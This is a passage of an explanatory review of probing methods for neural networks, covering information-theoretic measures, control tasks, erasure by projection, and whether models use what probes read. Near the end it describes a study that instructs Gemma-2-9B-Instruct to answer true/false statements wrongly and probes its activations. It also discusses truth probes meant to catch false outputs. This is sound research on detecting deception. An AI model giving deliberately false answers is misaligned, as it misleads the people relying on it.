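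Defining probing as the estimation of mutual information has an awkward consequence, which Pimentel and colleagues point out themselves. Assume that BERT never produces the same activations for two different sentences. This is plausible, since each activation is a long list of real numbers, although the proof ignores rounding. Someone with unlimited computing power could then work back from the activations to the sentence. Call this reverse calculation BERT⁻¹, and let s be the sentence and z a grammatical property of it. By the data processing inequality, no calculation can add information about z, so

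I(z; s) ≥ I(z; BERT(s)) ≥ I(z; BERT⁻¹(BERT(s))) = I(z; s)

The first and last terms are the same, so all the terms must be equal. BERT's activations therefore contain exactly as much information about a sentence's grammar as the sentence itself.

Pimentel and colleagues call the search for syntax in BERT's activations "nonsensical" under their own definition, because the answer is known without training a probe. A perfect probe would measure how much information sentences carry about their grammar, which is a fact about the language. The proof doesn't depend on BERT's training, so it also applies to a network with random weights, as long as that network gives different sentences different activations.

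They still ran an experiment, comparing BERT's activations with fastText, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector. They call this kind of comparison a control function, c, because it replaces the activation h with a vector that depends only on the word. BERT's gain is the extra uncertainty it removes:

gain = H(z | c(h)) − H(z | h)

Uncertainty about an English word's part of speech was 3.61 bits without any vector, 0.39 with fastText and 0.23 with BERT, so BERT's gain over fastText was 0.16 bits. In Basque, the estimated gain was −0.06 bits. In theory, the gain can't be negative, because BERT's activations also reveal the word's identity. The estimate was negative because the probes were imperfect, even though Pimentel and colleagues had trained 50 deep probes for each estimate and kept the best. Researchers who set out to measure mutual information therefore measure, in practice,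 what a particular kind of probe can learn from a limited number of examples.

The two camps agree more about the need for controls than about which probe to use. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues that Hewitt and Liang's method of changing the labels is equivalent to Pimentel and colleagues' method of changing the representations, as long as the control is random. Pimentel and colleagues also accept that BERT may make syntax easier to extract, and they ask for a more rigorous definition of ease, which several proposals try to supply.

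### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, treat probing as a problem of sending a message. Alice has the activations and their labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If they share a good probe, Alice needs few bits, because the probe already predicts most of the labels. But Bob doesn't have the probe at first, so the message must also cover the cost of the probe:

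description length = bits for the probe + Σ −log₂ q(zᵢ | hᵢ)

The sum is the probe's total cross-entropy. A complex probe may make the sum smaller, but it costs more to send.

One way to pay for the probe is to describe its weights, using fewer bits for weights that need less precision. Another, the online code, never sends the weights. Alice sends a small first batch of labels without using a probe. Both she and Bob train the same probe on that batch, and she uses its predictions to send the next batch more cheaply. They then retrain on everything sent so far and continue. With K possible labels and t₁ examples in the first batch, the total is

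t₁ log₂ K + Σ (cross-entropy of each later batch under the probe trained on the earlier ones)

If the activations make the rule obvious, the probe learns it early and the later batches are cheap.

Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment with a larger probe. On ELMo's first layer, it scored 97.5% on the real tags and 91.9% on the random ones, so the tasks look fairly similar by accuracy. The description lengths were 85 kilobits for the real tags and 470 for the random ones, compared with about 5,100 for sending every tag without a probe. The method that describes the weights also removes unnecessary units from the probe. The two hidden layers shrank from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 for the real tags, but only to 272 and 260 for the random ones.

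Description length gives a more sensible result than selectivity on ELMo's input vectors, which do not depend on context. The probe predicted the random tags more accurately (96.3%) than the real ones (93.7%) from these vectors, because random tags do not depend on context either. But the random tags took 267 kilobits to send, compared with 163 for the real ones. Voita and Titov tried ten probe designs on this layer. Accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight of them, but description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

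The method's main weakness is that researchers must decide which probes count as simple. To calculate how many bits it takes to send the weights, Alice and Bob must agree beforehand on which weights are likely, and a researcher could choose this starting assumption to favour one kind of probe. The online code avoids sending the weights, but its result still depends on the probe's design and training.

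### Accuracy against complexity

Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) make this criticism of description length in *Pareto Probing* and propose showing the whole trade-off between accuracy and complexity. Three of them had also worked on the mutual-information paper, but here they argue that choosing a probe for accuracy alone reveals nothing about the representation. Choosing for simplicity alone fails too. For part-of-speech tagging, the simplest probes do best on one-hot vectors, which would implausibly suggest that vectors containing only the word's identity represent more grammar than BERT does.

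They train many probes on each representation and plot the accuracy of each against its complexity. A probe is Pareto optimal if no other is both simpler and more accurate, and the line through these probes is the Pareto frontier. One of their measures of complexity is how much of a training set the probe can memorise after someone has shuffled the labels. If A(c) is the best accuracy of any probe with complexity up to c, they summarise the frontier by the area under it:

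Pareto hypervolume = ∫ A(c) dc

A representation has a large area if simple probes already do well on it and complex ones do better still.

On part-of-speech tagging, this method still didn't show a clear advantage for BERT. In Basque, Finnish and Turkish, the fixed word vectors did better at every level of complexity, at least when complexity was measured based on the size of a linear probe's weights. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues attribute this to the task. Looking up each word's usual tag in a dictionary already scores 86% in English, so context can add little. When they asked probes to work out the grammatical structure of whole sentences, the area in English was 0.57 for BERT, 0.40 for fastText and 0.32 for one-hot vectors. BERT also led in three of the other four languages, but in Marathi it scored 0.25 to fastText's 0.27.

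They recommend publishing the curve along with the area because two frontiers can cross. In English part-of-speech tagging, one-hot vectors did best with simple probes, and ALBERT, a relative of BERT, did best with complex ones. Which of them represents parts of speech better therefore depends on how complex a probe is allowed to be.

### Information that a given probe can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, build that choice into the definition of information. Let V be the set of probes that someone is able or willing to use. The remaining uncertainty about z is the lowest average loss that any probe in V can achieve, and usable information is the reduction in uncertainty:

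H_V(z | h) = the minimum over q in V of the average of −log₂ q(z | h)

I_V(h → z) = H_V(z) − H_V(z | h)

Here H_V(z) is the lowest loss without the activation. If V contains every possible function, usable information is the same as mutual information.

The toy network's hidden layer has 1 bit of mutual information with the property "exactly one of a and b is 1", but a logistic probe (a linear probe with two labels) can use 0 bits of it. To see why, start with a probe whose weights are all zero, so that it gives "yes" a probability of ½ in all four cases. It is too low by ½ in the two "yes" cases and too high by ½ in the two "no" cases. The value a = 1 occurs in one case of each kind, so the errors cancel and changing the weight on a doesn't help at first. The same is true of b and of the constant. The loss of a logistic probe has no separate valleys, so if no small change helps, no large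 one does either. The lowest loss is therefore 1 bit, which is what the probe would pay without seeing a and b at all:

I_V = 1 − 1 = 0 bits

If V also contains probes with two hidden units, the usable information rises to 1 bit. It also reaches 1 bit for a logistic probe if the network has another layer that computes the property. Usable information, unlike mutual information, can therefore increase from layer to layer. Xu and colleagues compare this to decryption. An encrypted message contains all the information in the original, but a reader who can't break the code learns nothing from it.

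Usable information is also easier to estimate than mutual information, which is notoriously hard to estimate for long vectors. Xu and colleagues prove that if the log-probabilities lie between −B and B, then with N examples and a probability of at least 1 − 2δ,

estimation error ≤ 4R + 2B √(2 log(1/δ) / N)

R, the Rademacher complexity, measures how well the probes in V can fit random noise, which is closely related to what a control task tests. For typical families, both terms shrink in proportion to 1/√N, so quadrupling the number of examples halves the bound on the error. A larger family has a larger R and needs more data. This is a practical reason to restrict the probe, even for someone who has no other objection to complex probes.

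### Leaving out what a baseline already explains

Researchers often want to know what a representation adds to a simpler baseline, such as the identity of the word, but subtracting the baseline's score can give the wrong answer. *Conditional Probing and Usable Information*, Hewitt's companion to the 2021 paper on conditional probing, describes a sentence in which "record" appears as both a noun and a verb. A probe given only the words gets 75% of the tags right, because it gives both uses the same tag. A representation that contained the part of speech only where a word has an unusual one would score 25% by itself, 50 points below the baseline, even though it would contain exactly the information the baseline lacks.

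Conditional probing gives the second probe both the representation R and the baseline B, and measures the improvement over B alone:

I_V(R → z | B) = H_V(z | B) − H_V(z | R, B)

In the example, the two together score 100%, an improvement of 25 points. When V contains every function and B is a control function of the activation, this improvement is the gain that Pimentel and colleagues tried to estimate. Here, though, the true value can't be negative for any permitted V, because the probe can always ignore R.

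Hewitt reports testing the earlier suggestion about ELMo's layers with the method. The first layer's lead over the second on parts of speech fell by about half when the input vectors were used as the baseline. Word identity therefore seems to explain much of the lead, as Hewitt and Liang suspected. But the first layer still led, whereas selectivity had favoured the second.

These experiments used linear probes, which can't combine the baseline and the representation in nonlinear ways. Suppose the baseline is a bit a, the representation is a bit b, and the task is to predict whether exactly one of them is 1. Neither bit is useful alone, but together they determine the answer. A linear probe would still show no gain from adding b.

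### Does a system know what it makes easier to predict?

Hewitt argues for measuring ease because "a system knows exactly what it makes easier to predict." He imagines boxes that receive hard logic puzzles. Solving one means finding which of many statements must be true for a long formula to hold, which may take an impractical amount of computing. One box prints a nonsense word, "blep" or "fren", for each statement. A scientist discovers that one word means true and the other false, and that the words together solve the puzzle. Another box prints a unique serial number for each puzzle. With unlimited computing power, someone could work out the solution from either output, since the serial number identifies the puzzle. But only the first box saves any work, and Hewitt thinks only the first knows the solutions.

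This resolves the problem with mutual information. BERT's activations contain no more information about grammar than the sentence does, but BERT may have done much of the computation needed to extract it, whereas the camera has done none of the computation needed to classify its pictures.

Hewitt argues that it is worth finding out what is easy to extract from a network, even if the network never uses it, because researchers adapt general-purpose networks to many tasks and may never use the original outputs. A critic might say that a network doesn't know something it never uses. Hewitt responds that his is "not an agentive argument", and that one could equally say that a book has knowledge.

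The more serious objection is that how easy information is to extract depends on the probe. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes usable information as "observer-relative". In the toy network, a logistic probe extracts 0 bits about one property from the same two numbers that give a slightly larger probe 1 bit. It also seems odd to say that a network knows more whenever someone invents a better probe. Hewitt suggests either accepting this or saying that the better probe existed all along, in which case every experiment gives only a lower limit on what the network knows.

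If every method that could ever exist counts, as the second reply proposes, V grows until it contains every function, and usable information becomes mutual information again. The first reply is better because it keeps the limit on computation that made the idea useful. Under it, "BERT knows parts of speech" is shorthand for a claim about BERT and a stated family of probes. That claim is precise enough to test, but it can't establish what BERT encodes independently of any probe.

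### Linear probes and linear representations

Many researchers always use linear probes rather than choosing a probe family case by case. Some also take a linear probe's success as evidence that the network represents the property as a direction in activation space. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 612 papers that had used the name of this hypothesis by the end of 2025. They argue that the general claim is too vague to refute, since its defenders can always say that a counterexample wasn't one of the features they meant. A testable version has to specify the model, the layer, the feature and the data, and whether the claim is that a linear probe can read the feature or that the network uses it.

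A probe's accuracy depends on the choice of labels as well as on the probe's power. In the Othello model, linear probes were 62–75% accurate at classifying pieces as black or white, but 99% accurate at classifying them as the current player's or the opponent's. The lower accuracy with black/white labels was therefore poor evidence that the model didn't represent the board or stored it nonlinearly.

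Linear probes can also succeed on features with a nonlinear arrangement. Lee and colleagues list studies in which language models represent the days of the week in a circle. A straight line can separate any one day on the circle from the others, so a linear probe could still pick out each day without revealing that the days form a circle.

*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) shows that restricting a probe to linear functions may not limit it very much. A wide network computes so many different nonlinear functions of its input that a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of them, can approximate almost any smooth property, even if the network's weights are random. In a simulation with two hidden coordinates, linear probes on untrained networks recovered the coordinates almost perfectly once the networks had about 100 units.

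They therefore also run the prediction backwards and ask how much of the activation is a linear function of the property:

reverse R² = 1 − (average squared error in predicting h from z) ÷ (total variance of h)

A reverse score of 1 means that the property accounts for everything in the activations. In the simulation, networks with 1,024 units all had nearly perfect forward scores, but the reverse score was about 0.2 for an untrained network, 0.78 for one trained without a penalty on large weights, and 0.99 for one trained with the penalty.

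The researchers tested DINOv3, a network trained on images, using drawings in which they controlled the positions of people and animals. A linear probe on the activations explained 88% of the variation in these positions, but the positions explained only 18% of the variation in the activations. In an untrained copy, the positions explained 2%. Training had clearly made position more prominent in the activations, though most of their variation was still due to other things.

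A network with a low reverse score may still have a linear representation in the ordinary sense. An image network has to represent much more than position, so each property may take up only a small share of the activations. Position could be predicted more accurately from the largest DINOv3 model than from the smallest, but it took up a smaller share of the largest model's activations. The results are strong evidence against inferring a network's overall organisation from a linear probe, though Kutluozen and colleagues ran the tests on vision models, not language models.

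### Which measures the three views can accept

Someone who takes the store view can choose the most accurate probe, since it extracts the most information. But mutual information is a poor measure of the store's value, because it is the same for BERT's representations as for the sentences BERT reads. Stored knowledge is valuable when it saves work, so usable information is a better measure, with V set to the probes the user has the resources to run. Description length suits a user who has few labelled examples, and conditional probing suits one who already has a source that takes less computation to use.

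The agent view requires evidence that a competence carries over to new cases. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), which studies models that control robots, distinguishes weak from strong decodability. A feature is weakly decodable if a linear probe can read it from new inputs of the same kind as the training data, and strongly decodable if the same probe also works, without retraining, on deliberately altered inputs. A probe can have high selectivity even if the feature is only weakly decodable. In part-of-speech tagging, for example, most test words also occur in the training data, so a highly selective probe may still fail on unfamiliar words. Description length is lower when a probe can learn a rule from a few examples, which is closer to what the agent view requires, but the later batches of data used to calculate it usually resemble the earlier ones. Researchers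 who take this view can use any of these measures if they calculate them on altered inputs or unfamiliar words.

On the use view, V should contain the ways the downstream part could plausibly read the activation, rather than whichever probes are convenient. This is Harding's reason for using probes as proxies. Mutual information doesn't help here because it allows for readers far more powerful than any real layer. Usable information with a well-chosen V can show which properties the downstream part could use, but not which ones it does use. In the toy network, for example, the output doesn't depend on b.

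## Whether a model uses what a probe can read

The toy network ignores b by design. Networks trained on real tasks might also carry information that has no effect on what they do, and a probe's score might or might not give a hint of it. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) gives a formal condition for such unused information. A classifier f makes no use of a property M of its input O if

P(f(O) | do(M = m₁)) = P(f(O) | do(M = m₂)) for all values m₁ and m₂

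The "do" stands for an intervention, which sets the property to a value instead of selecting inputs that already have it. This matters because properties occur together. If sentences with plural subjects tended to be longer, a network that responded only to length would still give different outputs for singular and plural sentences. The condition can hold even when a probe reads M perfectly, as it does for b.

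### Training a network where a property is useless

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether probes could still read a property that was useless for the networks' task. They trained networks on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They took a standard dataset of 392,702 training pairs and kept the 69,652 in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense never varies in this control dataset, so it can't help a network choose an answer. They built two more control datasets in the same way, one with only singular subjects and one with only singular objects. For comparison, they trained the same kinds of network on equally large random samples of the full data.

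A probe with one hidden layer then predicted each property from the sentence vectors, using the test sentences of Conneau and colleagues, in which the property does vary. These are the scores for a network that reads each sentence in both directions and averages the results:

| Property | Trained on varied data | Trained on control data | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% | 50% |
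| Subject number | 79.5% | 78.8% | 50% |
| Object number | 76.1% | 75.5% | 50% |

Across four kinds of encoder, the two columns never differed by more than 2.6 points. Much of what the probes read came from the GloVe vectors the networks started with. When the researchers used random word vectors instead, the probe's accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. A probe on an inference network may therefore reveal more about GloVe than about inference. Some information about tense remained, and accuracy was again almost the same whether tense had varied in training (63.8%) or not (63.1%).

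This part of the study shows that the training task did not require tense, but not that the trained networks ignore it, because nobody changed the tense of a sentence to see whether a network's answer changed. A network that has only processed past-tense verbs has had no reason to learn to treat present-tense verbs the same way.

The study's artificial task closes that gap. The inputs are pairs of strings of up to 30 letters, and the second string "follows" from the first if both start with the same letter, so "ab" follows from "a" and "ba" does not. Ravichander and colleagues inserted a "c" somewhere after the first letter in a random half of the strings. The network learned the task from 20,000 pairs and answered every held-out pair correctly, which it could not have done if the presence of "c" had swayed its answers. Yet a probe could tell from the activations whether a string contained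 a "c" with 90.3% accuracy, compared with about 50% by chance.

Spare capacity seems to be part of the explanation. As the researchers shrank the network from 600 units to 10, its answers stayed just as accurate but the probe's accuracy fell. They also tried to make the network discard the letter by penalising it whenever a classifier trained alongside it could detect "c". This reduced that classifier to chance but didn't remove the information, since a new classifier trained afterwards still detected "c" at least 94.5% of the time at every penalty strength they tried.

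### Erasure by repeated projection

Researchers can remove a property from a trained network's activations, run the rest of the network on the result, and check whether its output gets worse. This doesn't require control over the training data, which researchers rarely have. The usual tool is iterative nullspace projection, which *Null It Out* (2020) describes.

The method starts with a linear probe for a property such as singular or plural. Let w be the probe's weights and h an activation. The probe's decision depends on w·h, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. Projection subtracts the part of h that lies along w:

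h′ = h − (w·h / ‖w‖²) w

If w is (1, 1) and h is (3, 1), then w·h is 4 and ‖w‖² is 2, so h′ is (3, 1) − 2 × (1, 1) = (1, −1). Then w·h′ is 0, as it is for every other activation, so the probe gives them all the same score and does no better than guessing.

One projection often fails to remove all the information, because several directions may each carry part of it. Suppose an activation is (z, z), where z is 1 for plural and −1 for singular, and the first probe uses only the first entry. Projection leaves (0, z), and a second probe can still read z. The researcher trains a new probe on the projected activations, projects again, and repeats until a new probe does no better than always choosing the most common label. If there are more than two labels, the probe has a weight vector for each, and every round removes all of these directions from the activations.

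### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) applied this to BERT. They erased a property from the last layer's activations and measured how well BERT could still predict words. Removing any directions may make predictions worse, so as a baseline they removed the same number of random directions.

In their first experiment, BERT could see the word it had to predict, and without any edit it was right 94% of the time.

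| Property | Probe accuracy | Commonest label | Directions removed | Word prediction, random removal | Word prediction, property erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 12.3% | 7.1% |
| Part of speech (45 tags) | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 56.5% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech (12 tags) | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 92.6% | 83.1% |
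| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 93.9% | 94.3% |

From the probes alone, one would have guessed that BERT relies more on phrase starts than on types of name (person, organisation and so on). The probe for phrase starts was 26 points more accurate than always guessing the most common label, while the probe for types of name was only seven points more accurate. But erasing types of name lowered BERT's accuracy by 11 points, far more than random removal did, and erasing phrase starts did not lower it at all.

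Elazar and colleagues report that probe accuracy did not correlate with the effect of erasure across the six properties (a rank correlation of about 0.09). Six properties are too few to establish this, because a true correlation anywhere from about −0.8 to 0.8 would be compatible with the result. Direct comparisons, like the one between names and phrase starts, are therefore stronger evidence. The row for grammatical roles is very weak evidence, because removing 738 directions from BERT's activations, which have 768 entries, would hurt performance on almost any task.

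BERT may still use phrase boundaries, despite the result for phrases. When the researchers hid the words from BERT, as in its training, erasing phrase ends from the last layer lowered its accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing information at random lowered it only to 57.3%. Erasing the boundaries from middle layers did more damage. BERT may use this information before the last layer, even though a probe can still read it there.

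For part of speech, the pattern of errors supports the claim that BERT uses the information. With words hidden, erasing the 12 tags cut BERT's accuracy on conjunctions from 78.0% to 4.3% and on determiners such as "the" from 82.3% to 16.6%, but on nouns only from 42.9% to 34.3%. Part of speech helps less with nouns because it leaves thousands of candidates for the hidden word, compared with only a few for a determiner. After the erasure, BERT predicted "rotate", "say" and "final" in place of "and", "of" and "a". Harding asks for this kind of change, in which the output gets worse in a way that fits the missing property.

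In a second control, the researchers gave the correct tags back to the output layer and retrained it. In the first experiment, where they had erased the 12 tags, this raised accuracy from 61.9% to 97.3%, about as high as if they had added the tags without erasing anything. When they had erased grammatical roles instead, accuracy recovered only to 73.8%, which confirms that this erasure had destroyed other information too.

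Erasure and probing results also differed on which layers matter for part of speech. With words hidden, erasing part of speech information did the most harm around layer 3 and at layer 12, but probes could read it accurately only towards the last layers. Searching for the layer with the best probe score would have missed layer 3.

### Probes that led to states a network uses

Two years before amnesic probing, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues used probes in *Under the Hood* (2018) to find a state that a language model does seem to use. Their model was an LSTM, which reads one word at a time and carries two vectors forward, a hidden activation and a memory cell. They tested whether it gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the incorrect one, such as "suggests" rather than "suggest" after "An official estimate issued in 2003".

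The probes predicted the verb's number from the model's activations. In the upper layer's memory cell, they averaged 91% accuracy on sentences where the model chose the right verb and 65% on sentences where it chose the wrong one. The difference was already present at the subject, before any misleading noun appeared, which suggested that the model's errors began with storing the subject's number badly.

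The researchers therefore stopped the model just after the subject, and moved its activations a small step in the direction that lowered the probe's error:

h′ = h − η ∂L/∂h

Here L is the probe's loss on the correct label, and η, the step size, was 0.5. The model then processed the rest of the sentence as usual. Its accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on ordinary sentences and from 70.7% to 75.6% on nonsense sentences with the same grammar. Probes on later words still detected the correction, in some cases more strongly.

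A rise in accuracy is better evidence of use than a fall, because a clumsy edit can easily make a model worse but is unlikely to make it choose the right verb more often. But the test contains only 41 ordinary sentences, and the first improvement is just three of them. The second is 18 sentences out of 369, and all 369 are variants of the same 41. Giulianelli and colleagues also compared their edit only with no edit, not with a random edit of the same size.

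Experiments on larger models have since given similar results. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), a review, describes two experiments on BERT. In one, changing what BERT's activations encoded about relative clauses changed its choice of verb in line with English grammar. The other erased information about grammatical number from BERT layer by layer.

The best-known case is a model that predicts moves in the board game Othello. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained probes to label each square as black, white or empty from the model's activations. Nonlinear probes, which had a hidden layer, did well, but linear probes did poorly. The researchers then adjusted the activations until the nonlinear probe's reading of one square changed, and the model's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board. The model was therefore using information that linear probes had largely failed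 to read. It can't just have been recalling games from its training, because the adjustment worked even for boards that no legal game could produce.

Later that year, Neel Nanda and colleagues replaced the colours with the labels "current player's piece" and "opponent's piece", which linear probes could read. The model predicts moves for both sides, and what makes a move legal depends on whose pieces are whose, not on their colour. A small table shows why the choice of labels matters so much to a linear probe:

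| Player to move | Does the piece belong to that player? | Colour of the piece |
|---|---|---|
| Black | yes | black |
| Black | no | white |
| White | yes | white |
| White | no | black |

A piece is white when exactly one of two conditions is true: White is to move, or the piece belongs to the opponent. Neither is true in the first row of the table, one is true in the second and third, and both are true in the fourth. This is the "exactly one" property from the toy network, which no linear rule can compute from the two conditions. A linear probe can therefore fail on colour even if the activations encode both conditions in the simplest possible form.

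The networks that track verb number and the state of the board need that information to do well at the task they were trained on, whereas the network in the inference experiment doesn't need tense. That is a reason to expect a network to use the information, but an intervention is still needed to check, since the network may find another way to do the task.

### How interventions can mislead

Projection can miss information that the network uses, because it removes only what linear probes can find. A linear probe trained in the usual way learns nothing about a property like "exactly one" in the toy network, so the procedure would stop before removing anything, even if later layers used the property. Elazar and colleagues write that a model cannot use information that a probe reads only at chance level, but this holds only if the probe is at least as powerful as the rest of the network.

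Their own results on BERT show that much of a property can be recovered after linear erasure. With words visible, they erased part of speech from one of the first seven layers and then trained new probes on the layers above. Those probes lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy. The later layers had rebuilt the property, perhaps from nonlinear traces or from the marker tokens that BERT adds to each text, which the researchers had not edited.

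A network may also store the same information in two places. Suppose it has two copies of a bit and outputs 1 if either copy is 1. Setting one copy to zero does not change the output, even though the network uses both. Barez and colleagues therefore warn that unchanged performance after an erasure does not establish that the information is unused.

Erasing one property, such as a word's grammatical role, can also damage correlated properties, such as the word's position in the sentence. Many rounds of projection increase this risk. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compared 35 rounds with a single well-chosen projection for removing gender from word vectors. The single projection kept linear probes from recovering gender about as well, and it changed the similarities between other words less.

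Repeated projection can also produce activations unlike any the network normally computes. *Shielded Representations* (2023) points out that each round shortens the vectors, so they would eventually shrink to zero. Even a single projection can do this if, for example, an entry is always 1 for plural and −1 for singular. Projecting it away sets the entry to 0, a value the later layers may never have received. How they respond to 0 may reveal little about how they treat 1 and −1.

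One remedy is to swap information between inputs instead of deleting it. In activation patching, as Barez and colleagues describe it, the researcher runs the network on two inputs that differ in the property, and replaces the part of one activation that lies along the probe's direction with the corresponding part of the other:

h₂′ = h₂ + ((w·h₁ − w·h₂) / ‖w‖²) w

The amount along w is now one that the network computed for a real input. If the output for the second input shifts towards the output for the first, the network was using information along w, though that information may still be about a correlated property. The combination of old and new parts may also still be unusual. The survey adds that a direction found on one set of inputs may not work on another.

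### Results from 2026

Studies of newer models keep finding gaps between what probes read and what interventions change, but the size of the gap depends on the model. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) examined how four models encode the broader concept that a narrower one belongs to. The accuracy of its linear method ranged from about 0.5 to 0.9. A second score, which measured how well edits along the same directions controlled the models' word predictions, mostly ranged from 0.35 to 0.7. Two Llama models scored fairly high on both, while Qwen3 14B often had reasonable accuracy but responded weakly to the edits.

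*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that a probe on Chameleon-7B, a model of text and images, told two tasks apart with 100% accuracy at all 32 layers, but edits had by far their clearest focus at layer 5. The two tasks used different vocabulary, which made them easier for the probe to tell apart. A probe restricted to a single direction worked only in about the first half of the network, so it didn't single out layer 5 either.

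*Representation Without Control* (2026) found a similar result in Gemma, a family of open models from Google. It studied the realization effect, people's tendency to take different risks after a realized loss than after a loss on paper. A linear probe could read the relevant condition from the activations, but steering (adding a vector to the activations to push the output a certain way) failed. The study does not show whether this result is specific to Gemma, to this effect, or to tasks with numerical answers.

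### Three tests on a robot model

The study that separated weak from strong decodability in robot models, *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, adds steerability as a third and harder test. A feature is steerable if moving the activations along the probe's direction makes the model act as though the feature had really changed. The feature in question was the share of a task still to be done:

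τ = 1 − t/T

where t is the current time step and T the last one. A linear probe on the first layer of the language part of the model predicted this very well on familiar inputs, explaining 95% of its variance. The researchers then changed the instruction from, say, "put the pear onto the plate" to "put the apple onto the plate", without changing the camera images. A robot that is moving the pear makes no progress with the apple, but the probe's predictions hardly changed. Progress was only weakly decodable with this probe, which had probably learned to rely on the images alone.

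The researchers trained a second probe, at layer 10, on both ordinary examples and examples with swapped instructions. It passed the test but explained only 33% of the variance on ordinary inputs. Its success is hard to interpret because the researchers labeled every swapped example "no progress yet". The probe could have learned to produce that label by detecting that the instruction didn't match the scene.

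For the steering test, the researchers shifted the first layer's activations by an amount that should have changed the reading by 0.2. Probes on the following layers showed no change, whereas the correction in the LSTM had lasted. The robot's planned actions also stayed far from those in the later part of the demonstration, which the edit was meant to imitate. The researchers conclude that progress is readable but not steerable. However, they took the direction from the first-layer probe, which had failed the test with swapped instructions. If that probe reads a visual cue that correlates with progress, changing the cue is a poor test of whether the model uses progress. The layer-10 direction would have been a fairer choice.

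### Which parts of a probe's direction matter

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe whose direction affects behaviour and asked which parts of that direction are responsible. They instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer wrongly when judging factual statements as true or false. The probe separated true from false statements with an AUC of .98.

To break activations into parts, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a weighted sum of a few directions chosen from a large stock, here 16,384. These directions are called features:

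h ≈ Σ fᵢ dᵢ, and so w·h ≈ Σ fᵢ (w·dᵢ)

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i and fᵢ is how active the feature is. The researchers ranked the features by how closely they align with the probe, |w·dᵢ|, and separately by how sensitive the model's preference for "True" over "False" was to each one. The two top-100 lists shared only 12 features, though that is far more than the 0.6 expected by chance. The researchers then removed features 16 at a time and counted how many answers flipped.

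| What they removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|
| The probe's whole direction | 18.1% |
| 16 features that contribute most to the probe's score | 17.6% |
| 16 features high on both lists | 12.1% |
| 16 features most aligned with the probe | 6.1% |
| 16 features to which the output is most sensitive | 5.4% |
| 16 random features | 0.8% |

The top row shows that the probe had found a direction the model uses, at least for some of its answers, so the paper's title needs qualifying. The attempt to identify the features responsible from the probe's weights alone failed. Alignment doesn't account for how active a feature is, and selecting features by both alignment and activity flipped almost as many answers as removing the whole direction. These results support the older conclusion that probe accuracy doesn't establish use, but not the stronger claim that probes generally find information the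 model doesn't use.

The edits did not make the model honest. In one test on 800 statements, removing the features high on both lists flipped 90 answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. Tiwari and colleagues explain that these features supply evidence for answering "True", so removing them makes the model more likely to answer "False" whether or not the statement is true. They studied one layer of one model, and they don't claim to have found a mechanism for deception.

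They also found a problem with a more ordinary linear probe, trained by logistic regression. Its accuracy on the training data stayed between 98% and 100% however strongly they penalised large weights. But of the features that ranked in the top 30 by weight under either the weakest or the strongest penalty, only 7% did so under both. Equally accurate probes can therefore give their largest weights to quite different features, and not all of these can be the ones the model uses.

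### Right answers that the model does not give

A probe can also find the right answer inside a model that gives a wrong one. Sok and colleagues report that a trained probe could pick out the correct answer in 27–31% of their models' failures. A control probe trained on random labels did so in 10–15%, so the procedure itself explains some of the successes, but not most of them. Different methods of reading the activations only partly agreed on which failures had a recoverable correct answer.

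When a probe can read the correct answer from a model's activations but the model answers incorrectly, the information may still have reached the model's output scores. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a small example. Suppose that the correct answer Z is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and that the model gives answer 0 a score of 0 and answer 1 a score of Z − 2. The second score is then either −2 or −1, so the model always answers 0 and is wrong half the time. A probe on the activations could be right every time, but so could anyone who looked at the second score, which is −2 when Z is 0 and −1 when Z is 1. Only the final step of choosing the highest score discards the information. To show that the network lost the information earlier, a researcher would have to compare the probe with an equally well-trained reader of the scores, not with the model's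 final answer.

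## Whether a probe reads the property or something correlated with it

A probe that seems to find the right answer inside a model may have found something that usually accompanies right answers. The probe's performance can't settle which it found. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) shows this with two imaginary probes, both meant to read whether a restaurant review praises the service. Let T be 1 for good service and 0 for bad, and let N be 1 for good food and 0 for bad. One probe outputs T, and the other outputs T + 0.5N.

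| Service | Food | Score T | Score T + 0.5N |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | good | 1 | 1.5 |
| good | bad | 1 | 1 |
| bad | good | 0 | 0.5 |
| bad | bad | 0 | 0 |

Both probes rank every review with good service above every review with bad service, so both have a perfect AUC. But the second probe's score also changes when only the food changes.

Most of the debate about this problem has been over probes for truth. A probe that could detect whether a model represents a statement as true would help people catch false outputs. But true statements also tend to be familiar and widely believed, so the probe may be detecting one of those properties instead.

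### Truth with and without labels

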